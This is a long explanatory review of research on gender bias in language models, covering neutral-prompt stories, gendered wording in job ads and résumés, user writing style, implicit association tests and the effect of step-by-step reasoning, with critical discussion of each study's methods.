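Only two models still put girls in boys' roles more often than the reverse. For one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result is not statistically significant without the three pairs that state the writer's gender, which shouldn't count as stereotypes anyway. Three models did the opposite and gave about a quarter to a third of the feminine sentences to boys. The gap that inspired the original paper no longer appears in OpenAI's models.

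These results make a single industry-wide overcorrection in favour of girls unlikely, at least for this task. They also show that one test predicts little about another. Gemini 2.5 wrote most engineers as women, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never assigned a masculine sentence to a girl. The tests used different model versions and different tasks, so either could explain the difference.

Both papers also include a test that tells us more about the cause of the bias than about neutral prompts. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They reasoned that if training about gender equality caused the bias, it should be stronger for abuse than for torture, because abuse is more central to the debate about gender equality. GPT-4's answers matched this prediction.

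The ten newer models had an average gap between male and female victims of 2.1 points for abuse and 0.8 for torture on a seven-point scale, again as predicted. But GPT-5.5 had a gap of more than four points for both, Mistral Small 4 had a clear gap only for torture, and three had none. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, so models may have learned this preference from human writing.

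### What outsiders can't check

Most chatbot developers keep their base models and training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a preference for women came from web text, from examples the developer chose, or from the tastes of the people who rated the answers.

A chatbot can also receive hidden instructions from its developer before the user's message. Bolzoni and Capraro tested nine of their ten models through the ordinary apps or websites, so their results show what users get but may reflect such instructions as well as the model's own behaviour. Kotek and colleagues warned that additional rules might have changed some of the answers they collected.

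Differences between models from one company only hint at the role of later training. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals masculine and GPT-4o 40%. Finkley and colleagues think later training probably contributed, but they can't rule out differences in the pre-training text. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports a similar split between GPT-5 nano, which was among the most balanced of 12 models in how it spread men and women over occupations, and GPT-5 mini, which was much less balanced.

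In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh calls the idea that developers deliberately teach chatbots neutrality a hypothesis, and says of chatbots that researchers "can only poke at them from the outside". Developers could settle this without releasing the training data by publishing how often a model writes "he", "she" or neither in a fixed set of stories at each stage of training.

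### A test in Italian

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) adapted Kotek and colleagues' approach to Italian, where most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. They chose three pairs of titles that reveal as little about gender as possible: manager and assistant, principal and teacher, chef and sous-chef. Each prompt described a work situation using "lui" (he) or "lei" (she) and asked which of the two people the pronoun referred to. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 3,600 answers in total.

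When the prompt used "she", Gemini chose the assistant every time and GPT-4o mini did so 97% of the time. When it used "he", GPT-4o mini chose the manager 94% of the time. For "she", Gemini never chose the principal and chose the chef only 7% of the time. GPT-4o mini usually chose the teacher for both pronouns, but it chose the principal for 32% of the "he" prompts and 7% of the "she" prompts.

In every pair, the second job is also the junior one. The models may therefore link women with lower rank rather than with assisting or teaching. The prompts contain a pronoun, so they test how a model interprets a given gender, not which gender it supplies when none is given.

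Both models were also tested on the English story task by Chen and colleagues, where each made most of its characters women. A model can therefore write mostly female characters and still fail to link "she" to the manager. The two tests differed in both language and task, so measuring how much each matters would require running the Italian prompts in English or the story task in Italian.

Italian also makes it harder to avoid gender. A lawyer is "avvocato" or "avvocata", and a writer who wants to stay neutral has to use an invented form such as "avvocat*". *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence completions from nine open models in English and Italian and found that the models struggled with gender-neutral wording, especially in Italian. Developers who rely on neutral answers to prevent bias may therefore get much less protection outside English.

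### Should a model leave gender open?

If a prompt doesn't specify someone's gender, the most accurate answer often doesn't either. Kotek and colleagues argue that models should flag ambiguous sentences. The four models they tested did so in only 5% of their first answers, although three of them mostly identified the ambiguity when the researchers asked about it. If a user asks about a real but unnamed doctor, "he" and "she" are both guesses, and the user may act on them. Neutral wording also includes people who are neither men nor women.

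*Neutrality Bites* argues against neutrality as a general policy. When a model leaves gender out of 57% of its stories but makes nearly all of the remaining characters male, a child who reads many of these stories will meet plenty of heroes and hardly any heroines, even though the model seems careful. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes this harm more generally. A group can lose out by being left out as well as by being portrayed badly.

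The neutral answers weren't especially inclusive either, since almost all of the neutral pronouns were "it". The models used "they" for a single animal in only two of the 23,800 stories, compared with about 3% of those written by people.

Some evidence suggests that neutral answers replaced female characters in particular. People wrote more female cats than any other female animal, and the models avoided gender in 89% of their river stories about cats, compared with 53% for people. For birds, the figures were 99% and 64%. If models learned to write "it" mainly in place of "she", neutrality would remove more female characters than male ones.

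GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the fewest neutral answers, but their extra gendered characters were male. OLMo 3 gave the most neutral answers and had the highest share of females among its gendered characters. Telling a model to stop avoiding gender could therefore just produce more male characters. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but neutrality can't be the only reason that female animals are missing.

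Finkley and colleagues want developers to train models to spread characters more evenly across genders, with gender-neutral characters as one option. This would work for fiction, where no answer is wrong and variety is part of the point, but it would work badly for a question about an unnamed colleague, where a random gender would be another guess. Someone who asks for a single story can't tell whether the spread is even, so developers and auditors would have to check it over hundreds of answers. The researchers didn't train a model this way, so they don't know whether more female characters would also mean more stereotyped ones.

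## What does gendered wording in a prompt do to the answer?

A prompt can leave a person's gender unstated and still contain words stereotypically associated with one gender. Borchers and colleagues looked for such words in the advertisements that GPT-3 wrote. Other researchers put them in the prompt instead and check whether the answer changes.

These tests still provide evidence about training. A sentence about someone near a cosmetics store contains no information about that person's gender, so a model that writes "she" more often after reading it must have learned to associate cosmetics stores with women during training.

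But a change in the answer shows amplification only if the model links the wording to gender more strongly than its training text does. Suppose a model continues with "she" 20% of the time after "Someone was walking down the street" and 40% of the time after "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The model amplifies the link if "she" follows 30% of similar passages about cosmetics stores in its training text, but dampens it if "she" follows 50% of them. None of the experiments below includes this comparison with the training text.

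### A shop in the background

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) starts from a known flaw called semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. For example, a model may complete "He likes yellow. He works as" with "school bus driver".

The model could be drawing a far-fetched conclusion about the man who likes yellow. To test this, the researchers made the irrelevant fact about someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They tested base and chatbot versions of four small open models, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all nine, adding the sentence about Henry still moved the answer closer in meaning to koalas more often than would happen by chance. In four of them, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

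The researchers then tried the same thing with gender. They collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as nail salons, hardware stores, ballet and rugby, and wrote four kinds of sentence:

| Type of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. |
| Control for direct | Someone shopped at some store. |
| Indirect | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. |
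| Control for indirect | Someone was walking down the street. |

After each sentence, they asked for the person's likely gender. With the indirect sentences, concepts with a female stereotype raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% for the controls to 34.8%. The remaining answers were male or neutral. Across male and female concepts, the indirect sentences moved the answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct ones did.

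These prompts ask for a gender, so they aren't neutral. A second measurement came closer to a neutral prompt. The researchers gave the four base models only the first sentence and compared the probabilities of female and male words, mainly "she" and "he", as the next word:

shift = ln[P(female) / P(male)] after the concept − ln[P(female) / P(male)] after the control

They reversed the sign for concepts with a male stereotype, so a positive shift always meant a move towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones, about four-fifths as large. The effect was much larger for concepts with a female stereotype. A sentence about walking past somewhere like a cosmetics store typically made the odds of a female word about 2.5 times as high, while one about somewhere like a hardware store made the odds of a male word about 1.5 times as high.

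The controls aren't perfect matches, because "walked past a coffee shop" differs from "was walking down the street" in more than the shop. Neutral concepts like coffee shops also moved the base models slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the indirect sentences. This makes the effect of female concepts look too large and the effect of male concepts too small. The two errors cancel in the overall average, but the rise from 14.2% to 34.8% covers only female concepts, so it may be overstated. The error is probably small, since female concepts moved the models by 0.81 to 1.02 in the indirect sentences.

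The sampling method could also have enlarged that rise. The researchers sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. A model that gave "female" a probability of 8% and "male" 92% would then never answer "female", but it could once the concept raised "female" to 15%. Sampling doesn't affect the next-word probabilities, which moved in the same direction for 119 of the 124 concepts in the indirect sentences.

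Chen, West and Gonen treat a shop that someone merely walks past as irrelevant to that person's gender. This is nearly true in real life but perhaps not in writing, because authors choose what to put in a scene and may mention a cosmetics store more often when the character is a woman. A model that predicts text accurately would then have to make "she" more likely after such a mention. The researchers confirmed, using word embeddings learned from real text, that each of their concepts is associated with the expected gender. That check doesn't measure how often "she" follows a sentence about walking past a shop, so the model's shift could be smaller or larger than the one in its training text.

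The result suggests that background details can skew tests of chatbots that use neutral prompts. In a story about an engineer waiting for a bus, for example, a chatbot might make the engineer a woman more often if the prompt puts the stop outside a nail salon than if it puts it outside a gun shop. However, the test prompts were only a sentence or two long, and a single shop may matter much less in a long request with many other clues.

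### Advertisements that change a candidate's score

Gaucher and colleagues studied how gendered wording in job advertisements affects human readers. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested its effect on six small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 40 invented advertisements, half with agentic wording and half with communal wording. Each model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender and almost no other information about the candidate.

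| Candidate | Agentic advertisements | Communal advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference of about 0.8 points for women was statistically significant, but the difference of about 0.3 points for men was not. The researchers describe this as a penalty for women in agentic advertisements, but most of the gender gap is an advantage for women in communal ones. Women scored 0.42 points above men in communal advertisements and only 0.13 points below them in agentic ones. The experiment included no neutrally worded advertisements, so it can't show whether agentic words lower women's scores or communal words raise them.

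Agentic advertisements had job titles such as regional director, and communal ones had titles such as patient care coordinator, so the models might have been reacting to the job rather than the wording. To check this, the researchers showed the models only the descriptions. The difference for women was still 0.69 points, and for men it was 0.28. When they showed only the titles, neither difference was significant.

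The words in the description therefore matter more than the title. But the descriptions came from different jobs, and removing the title "patient care coordinator" leaves the job's duties in the text. A stricter test would use an agentic and a communal version of each advertisement, as Gaucher and colleagues did. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used similar matched pairs in a separate experiment on race.

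The evidence that women and men are affected differently is also weaker than the two significance tests suggest. A significant change for one group and a nonsignificant one for the other doesn't mean the difference between the groups is significant, and the men's scores moved in the same direction as the women's. Each group's 120 scores came from the same 20 advertisements rated by six models, so a few unusual advertisements could have a large influence.

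When the researchers told the models to play the job seeker instead, the effect on women disappeared. Models playing a woman rated their interest at 8.35 for agentic advertisements and 8.47 for communal ones. The models therefore didn't reproduce the human result in the role closest to that of Gaucher and colleagues' participants, where it would be most expected. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that safety training suppresses openly stereotyped statements in the first person more than it suppresses subtle judgments of other people, but they didn't test that explanation.

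A real résumé would give a model much more information than "male" or "female". The researchers acknowledge that their nearly empty profiles probably make the effects larger than they would be in practice.

### What predicts the choice in real advertisements?

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job site. For each one, they asked six open models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview.

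The models' choices differed widely, with Ministral picking the woman for 1.4% of the advertisements and Gemma for 87.3%. Much of this difference had nothing to do with the jobs. When the researchers reversed the order of the two names in the prompt, Ministral's figure rose from 1.4% to 99.9%. Llama 3.1's hardly changed, staying at 41%, so the researchers chose that model to study the wording more closely.

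They first searched for words that predicted how likely Llama 3.1 was to pick the woman. Together, the words explained about half of the variation in that likelihood across advertisements the researchers had set aside for testing. Many fit familiar stereotypes. Words about empathy, honesty, mentoring, typing and flexible hours predicted the woman, and words about aggression, supervision, big data and night shifts predicted the man. But cooking and hospitality skills also predicted the man, and names of business software were split between the two for no obvious reason.

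The researchers then compared each word's score with the results of an earlier study of another job site. That study had identified words that employers used when they explicitly asked for a man or a woman, and words that were associated with a larger share of female applicants. The correlation was only 0.095 for the first group of words and 0.158 for the second. On this evidence, a word's link to one gender in employers' requests barely predicts its effect on Llama 3.1.

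Yet the model's choices matched employers' preferences well across broad occupation groups. The share of advertisements for which it picked the woman correlated at 0.84 with the share that explicitly asked for a woman. The correlation fell to 0.68 when larger groups counted for more, and to 0.48 across detailed occupations. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 2% of advertisements that mentioned a preferred gender, so the model wasn't just following instructions.

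Both results can be true. Scores for single words are noisy, and each one measures only what the word adds to the prediction beyond the other words. "Supervise", for example, may add little once "construction" is included. Averaging thousands of advertisements in an occupation removes most of the noise in single-word scores. The model may also have learned which kinds of work go with which gender without learning the vocabulary of Indian employers.

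Although the ordering matched, the contrast between jobs was not strong. Llama 3.1 picked the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs, so it chose a man about half the time even in stereotypically female work.

These results also can't show that any particular word caused a choice, because wording varies with the job. An advertisement that mentions aggression may be for a sales position, and the model could be reacting to the position rather than the word. The experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi is better evidence on wording because they controlled it, but their advertisements were artificial.

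Instructions that don't mention gender had far larger effects than most of the stereotyped vocabulary. When the researchers described Llama 3.1 as a person very open to new experiences, it picked the woman 95% of the time. When they described it as disagreeable, it refused to choose in most cases and picked the woman in only 11% of the rest. So a developer who finds that two prompts differ greatly in how often the model picks a woman can't assume that stereotyped wording is the cause.

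### The name or the adjectives?

In hiring, a prompt may contain gendered wording about the candidate as well as the job. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymized résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. One candidate appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", in one version and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead", in the other.

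Five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, each estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was slightly higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The gap could come from the name or from the adjectives, so the researchers separated them for 300 of the résumés. They added two mixed versions of each, one with the man's name, title and pronouns but the wording from the female version, and one the other way round. This let them calculate the effect of the name, title and pronouns and the effect of the wording, which add up to the whole gap. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, which left four models. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary for the female version, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be chance.

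| Model and role | Man's name and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
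| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the name raised it in only four. Removing names from résumés, a common way to make hiring fairer, would leave much of this gap in place if men and women describe themselves differently. Telling the model it was an expert trained in fairness didn't remove the effect of wording either.

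But higher pay for male-coded wording may not be gender bias, because the male versions could include phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and people in those positions do tend to earn more. In the main study, the gap remained positive when both versions happened to contain the same leadership phrase, although it was clearly above zero in only six of the ten combinations. Those pairs still differed in their names, an adjective and a sentence about colleagues. A language model had written the phrases, and no human readers had checked that they were equally impressive.

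The models also wrote short recommendations, in which words copied from the résumés could look like stereotypes. Women's recommendations contained more adjectives about warmth, and men's contained more about assertiveness. Most of these differences shrank sharply when the researchers removed the adjectives that appeared in only one of the two résumés. In the recruiter role, for example, GPT-4o mini's difference in warmth fell from 2.28 percentage points to 0.06, so the model had mostly repeated adjectives from the résumés.

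Copying didn't explain all of the difference. In the same role, 70% of DeepSeek's difference in warmth remained. In the smaller experiment, however, the name had almost no detectable effect on these adjectives. Only one of 16 tests was significant, and its result went against the stereotype.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés, supports the same conclusion. The researchers counted agentic and communal words in résumés that models wrote for candidates presented as men or women, and found no broad difference between the two groups. A candidate's gender may therefore influence a model's choice of adjectives less than the adjectives already in the prompt do.

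To measure amplification, researchers would have to count only the gendered words that the model adds by itself. If a user's notes describe a woman as "caring" and the model's letter repeats the word, the output matches the prompt, and comparing it with the training text would be pointless.

### Requests written in a style associated with women

The user's own writing style can also be gendered. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, draw on research that links women's writing with hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" rather than "I". They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version added these features and the other was direct and plain, and they gave both to GPT-4 and three open models.

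Replies to prompts in the women-associated style were generally easier to read, with shorter words and less formal language. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. The resignation letters showed few differences, but there were only 27.

The differences were small. In a second run with GPT-4, prompts in the women-associated style produced job applications with an average reading level of about grade 13.3, compared with 13.7 for the direct style. For emails, the figures were 9.6 and 9.9. The replies weren't reliably shorter in that run. An email that is easier to read isn't necessarily worse, since business writers often aim for plain language.

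In an interview with Dunham (2026, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*), Field warned that colleagues may judge people by the text a chatbot writes for them. The researchers' evidence for this is thin. They had GPT-4, rather than human readers, compare 105 pairs of documents and say which author seemed more competent. It chose the document from the direct request 25 times and the other document 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie.

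The rewritten requests were also rather extreme, and few users of either gender write to a chatbot that way. One was a request to "sort of polish up" a cover letter, with two versions of "don't you think?" in a few lines. Human raters gave the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the direct ones 4.33. Of the real chatbot requests the researchers checked, about 5% contained a hedge and fewer than 1% contained a tag question.

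It is also unclear whether gender has anything to do with the effect. When the researchers added an instruction to sign the document with a man's or a woman's name, the name made no detectable difference to the complexity of the replies. A simple classifier applied to the internal activity of a small Llama model could tell the two writing styles apart with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender, but then a woman's name should probably have had some effect too. The models may instead respond to hesitant, informal requests in a certain way, whoever writes them. Women would still be affected more often if they write like this more often, but the cause wouldn't be a stereotype about women.

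### Is the model just copying the user's style?

A chatbot may answer a casual request casually, and this mirroring alone could explain the results. Van Koevering and Field tested this by checking how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of the reply. It explained at most 34% of the variation between replies, and usually much less. For formality, the figure was no more than about 8%. They conclude that mirroring can't account for the differences.

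That conclusion doesn't follow from these percentages, which measure how much of all the variation between replies comes from mirroring. Replies also vary for many other reasons, such as the subject of the email. The conclusion depends instead on how much of the difference between replies to the two styles comes from mirroring. The direct requests scored about 15 points higher on the formality scale than the women-associated ones, while GPT-4's emails differed by 2.9 points. If each extra point of formality in a request added just 0.2 points to the reply, mirroring would produce a 3-point difference, enough to account for the entire effect. Mirroring could still explain only a small part of the overall variation.

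Another test measured whether the replies were simpler because they had copied hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives or "we" from the request. These features explained part of the difference for a few of the measures. This is a better test of mirroring, but it covers only four features. A model could also copy a request's sentence length or conversational tone without copying any of these features.

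Some results count against simple copying. The women-associated requests had at least seven times the density of polite phrases, but the replies were about equally polite. GPT-4 seems to base an email's politeness on what is normal for emails.

Part of the effect may come from text outside the email itself. In one of the paper's examples, the model responds to a direct request by writing the email straight away, but responds to "Let's compose an email together" with a friendly introduction before the draft. If the researchers measured the whole reply, such introductions would make it look less formal even if the emails were identical. Scoring only the email would remove this problem. Researchers could then test for mirroring by comparing women-associated and direct requests that are equally long, complex and formal, and checking whether the emails still differ.

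## Does a balanced answer mean the stereotype is gone?

A chatbot may reject the claim that women are bad managers and still give Ben the management task when asked to divide two tasks between him and Julia. Preference training rewards fair answers to questions that are obviously about prejudice. A model can learn to give such answers while keeping the link between management and men's names that it learned in pre-training. A fair answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when a request isn't obviously about prejudice.

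### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, who may hide a prejudice or not know they have one. Their best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) explains the test using a version about race. In one round, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, with White people and "good" on one side of the screen and Black people and "bad" on the other. In the next round, White people share a side with "bad" and Black people with "good". People are much slower in that round, which suggests that the first pairing comes to mind more easily.

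Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for chatbots by measuring choices instead of speed. One item works like this:

1. The researchers take two names, Julia and Ben, and two sets of words, one about weddings and one about offices.
2. They shuffle the words into a single list.
3. They ask the model to write one of the two names after each word.
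4. They calculate how well the choices fit the stereotype:

bias = (wedding words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

A score of 1 means that every word went to the stereotypical name, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype.

In another item, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after seven, five of them humanities, and "boy" after the other seven, five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A single list like this is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each subject would produce at least ten stereotypical choices out of 14 about 9% of the time. The researchers therefore used more than 33,000 prompts that varied the wording and listed the words in random order.

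### Fair answers, stereotyped lists

Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it pointed this out 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with openly sexist statements.

They then ran the association test on eight chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all eight. On average, the answers leaned towards 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. All eight models linked science more with boys. The models also tended to link women with the home and with words the researchers class as powerless, such as "supporter". Larger models generally had higher bias scores. No model refused the task, perhaps because a list of words doesn't look like a question about prejudice.

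However, the test doesn't let the model answer "either", so it can only score zero by spreading the words evenly. The stereotype is the most obvious pattern to sort them by, so a person who knows the stereotype but rejects it might produce the same list. The score also counts choices rather than probabilities, so even a slight preference for "Ben" can produce a high score.

A Dutch study illustrates the difference between learning an association and holding a prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used an association test to check whether seven models linked words from Straattaal, a form of urban slang, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. All of them did, and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had some of the highest scores. The scores rose further when the prompt explicitly named the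 language varieties and ethnic groups. If the models were hiding a prejudice, naming the groups should have lowered the scores. The rise makes more sense if the models used learned associations about who speaks Straattaal to complete a sorting task.

A model can also hold an association that one test doesn't detect. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in whether they show such associations, and warns that neutral-looking output doesn't prove a model is unbiased.

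### Do the scores predict what a model does?

The main objection to association tests is that a link between words may never affect anyone. Bai and colleagues tried to answer it by also giving models a matching set of decisions. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Seven of the eight models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Across all the stereotypes, the decisions were biased, but less strongly than the word associations.

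To test whether the two were connected, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

That link is probably overstated. GPT-4's word list was already in the conversation when it made its decision, and a model that has just written "Ben" after "management" is more likely to make a decision that matches. Running the two tasks in separate conversations would avoid this. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which makes them less like real use.

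A study of medical decisions provides some further support. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found biased associations in all of them. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices. The strongest associations were about race and social class, not gender.

Other results count against the link. In Bai and colleagues' own data, larger models had more biased associations but not more biased decisions. GPT-4 also discriminated less when it judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, although it favored men for science when it had to assign different subjects to a man and a woman. When Steed and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognize jobs, the models' pronoun preferences before fine-tuning barely predicted their bias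 afterward.

Bai and colleagues found similar biased associations in GPT-4o, yet Chen and colleagues found that, given neutral prompts, it made most of the workers in its stories women. The association test results therefore did not mean that GPT-4o would write mainly about men. But its stories still ordered jobs by gender much as human stereotypes do. An association test makes the model choose between a man and a woman for each word, so it mostly measures this ordering and gives little information about how often women appear overall.

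### More reasoning when the stereotype doesn't fit

Lai's own research adapts the speed measure from the human test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It counts the steps a model writes during a version of the sorting task. The models wrote more steps for information that went against common stereotypes than for information that fit them. Lai argues that this reveals something about how a model reaches its answer that the answer alone can't show.

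The measure could detect a stereotype in a model that sorts every word correctly, but a longer chain of reasoning can have other causes. Pairings that go against a stereotype are rarer in human writing, and a model may need more steps for any unusual pairing. A model trained to be careful about prejudice might also spend extra steps discussing whether the task is offensive. Reading the reasoning would help to separate these explanations, as would testing unusual pairings that have nothing to do with people.

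The human test is open to a similar objection. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption...*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 sessions of the test on 39 topics. The analysis suggests that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. This weakens the case for interpreting the models' extra steps as implicit bias just because they resemble slow human answers, though it doesn't show that those steps reflect caution too. The objection matters less for Bai and colleagues' test, which doesn't measure speed.

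### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the bias?

If stereotypes are quick associations, making a model reason before it answers might correct them. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, using five open models and four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an answer that contradicted the stereotype, and a version of "unknown", which was always correct because the question didn't contain enough information. The researchers compared direct answers with answers given after the instruction "Let's think step by step."

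Reasoning helped the two models that did worst without it. On BBQ, it raised how often Llama 3 8B chose "unknown" from 43% to 76%, and Mistral 7B from 64% to 95%. The other three models already chose it at least 97% of the time, but they did worse on StereoSet. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's StereoSet bias scores.

| Model | Prompt | "Unknown" | Stereotypical share of the other answers | Stereotypical share of all answers |
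|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Direct | 82% | 83% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Step by step | 75% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Direct | 78% | 87% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Step by step | 69% | 87% | 27% |
| QwQ | Direct | 64% | 67% | 24% |
| QwQ | Step by step | 64% | 85% | 31% |

All three models gave more stereotypical answers after reasoning, but the causes differed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less one-sided when it picked a gender, but it picked one more often. QwQ, which was trained specifically to reason, picked a gender just as often as before and followed the stereotype more closely when it did.

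Other researchers have also found that reasoning does not reliably reduce biased associations. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in the ten models they tested. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Bai and colleagues' word lists with reasoning switched on and off, and reports a reduction in some cases but not others.

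Pearman and colleagues then measured how strongly each attention head in the table's three models focused on the stereotypical option compared with its opposite. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier words influence the next one. Before a biased answer, small groups of heads focused strongly on the option the model then chose. Before an "unknown" answer, they hardly favored either option. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall but didn't consistently weaken these heads' focus on one option.

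Pearman and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to predict the model's answer from its internal activity. Most probes did this well whether or not the model used reasoning, even in layers where attention showed little bias. They conclude that reasoning changes the model's behavior only superficially and that gender bias remains inside the model.

The probe results don't show that a stereotype survives behind an "unknown" answer. The probes predicted which answer the model was about to give, and the model computes that answer from the same internal activity, so a good probe should be able to predict it whether or not the model is biased. To show that a stereotype survives, a probe would have to use only cases where the model answers "unknown" and predict which gender it would have picked without that option. The attention results are more informative, but they come from one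 test.

The written reasoning gives some idea of why the effect varies. Three of the researchers labelled 257 chains of reasoning by hand and used the labels to train classifiers, which labelled another 27,308. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before "unknown" ones. The only behavior associated with "unknown" answers was noticing that the question lacked information. In other cases, the model's answer did not match its reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help when it leads the model to notice that information is missing, which is much less likely when a user asks for a story about an engineer.

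### How the women are described

A story has no "unknown" option, and a model that writes about many female engineers can still describe them differently from male ones. Mickel and colleagues tested for this with neutral prompts, asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a persona or biography of someone in each of 63 occupations. On average, the models wrote about more women than men, even in male-dominated jobs, and the newer models produced a larger share of women.

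The researchers sorted the texts by the pronouns and titles in them and looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender. Among GPT-4o mini's engineers, "empowered" and "young" stood out for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men. They then repeated the search with prompts that stated the gender and compared the two sets of results:

lean = distance to the words for stated women − distance to the words for stated men

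They calculated each distance by using embeddings to match every word with the word closest in meaning in the other list, then averaging the results. The lean is negative when the words resemble those for stated women and positive when they resemble those for stated men.

The models described men and women in significantly different words, even though the prompts had not mentioned gender. Their descriptions of these women resembled the ones they wrote when asked to describe a woman. The newer model, GPT-4o mini, wrote about more women than GPT-3.5 did, but this resemblance was stronger in its answers, so it didn't describe women more like men.

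The score would detect harmless differences as well as stereotypes. To identify the stereotypes, the researchers grouped the words by theme and compared the themes with stereotypes that social scientists consider harmful. They also left out jobs in which either gender was the subject of fewer than 10% of the texts, so the results don't cover the most segregated jobs, where descriptions might differ most.

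*Job Unfair* compares base models with chatbots. Casula and colleagues had nine models complete sentences such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are", with "he" or "she" in other versions. Two people labelled 4,500 of the English and Italian completions by hand. These prompts state a gender, so they show how a model describes men and women rather than which gender it chooses.

In English, almost all the models used mainly communal wording for women. Compared with the base models, the chatbots used more agentic wording for women, but in most cases more communal wording too. The models used the least agentic wording for people called "they". Subject matter differed less between women and men than wording did. Completions discussed the person's identity or private life in 23% of cases for women and 21% for men, and appearance in 4% for women and 1% for men.

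The researchers also listed the words that most distinguished each gender. "Mother" was in the top five for women in all four base models, and it disappeared from the top ten in their chatbot versions. By itself this is weak evidence of a stereotype, because a mother is female by definition, and "father" was in the top five for men in three of the four base models.

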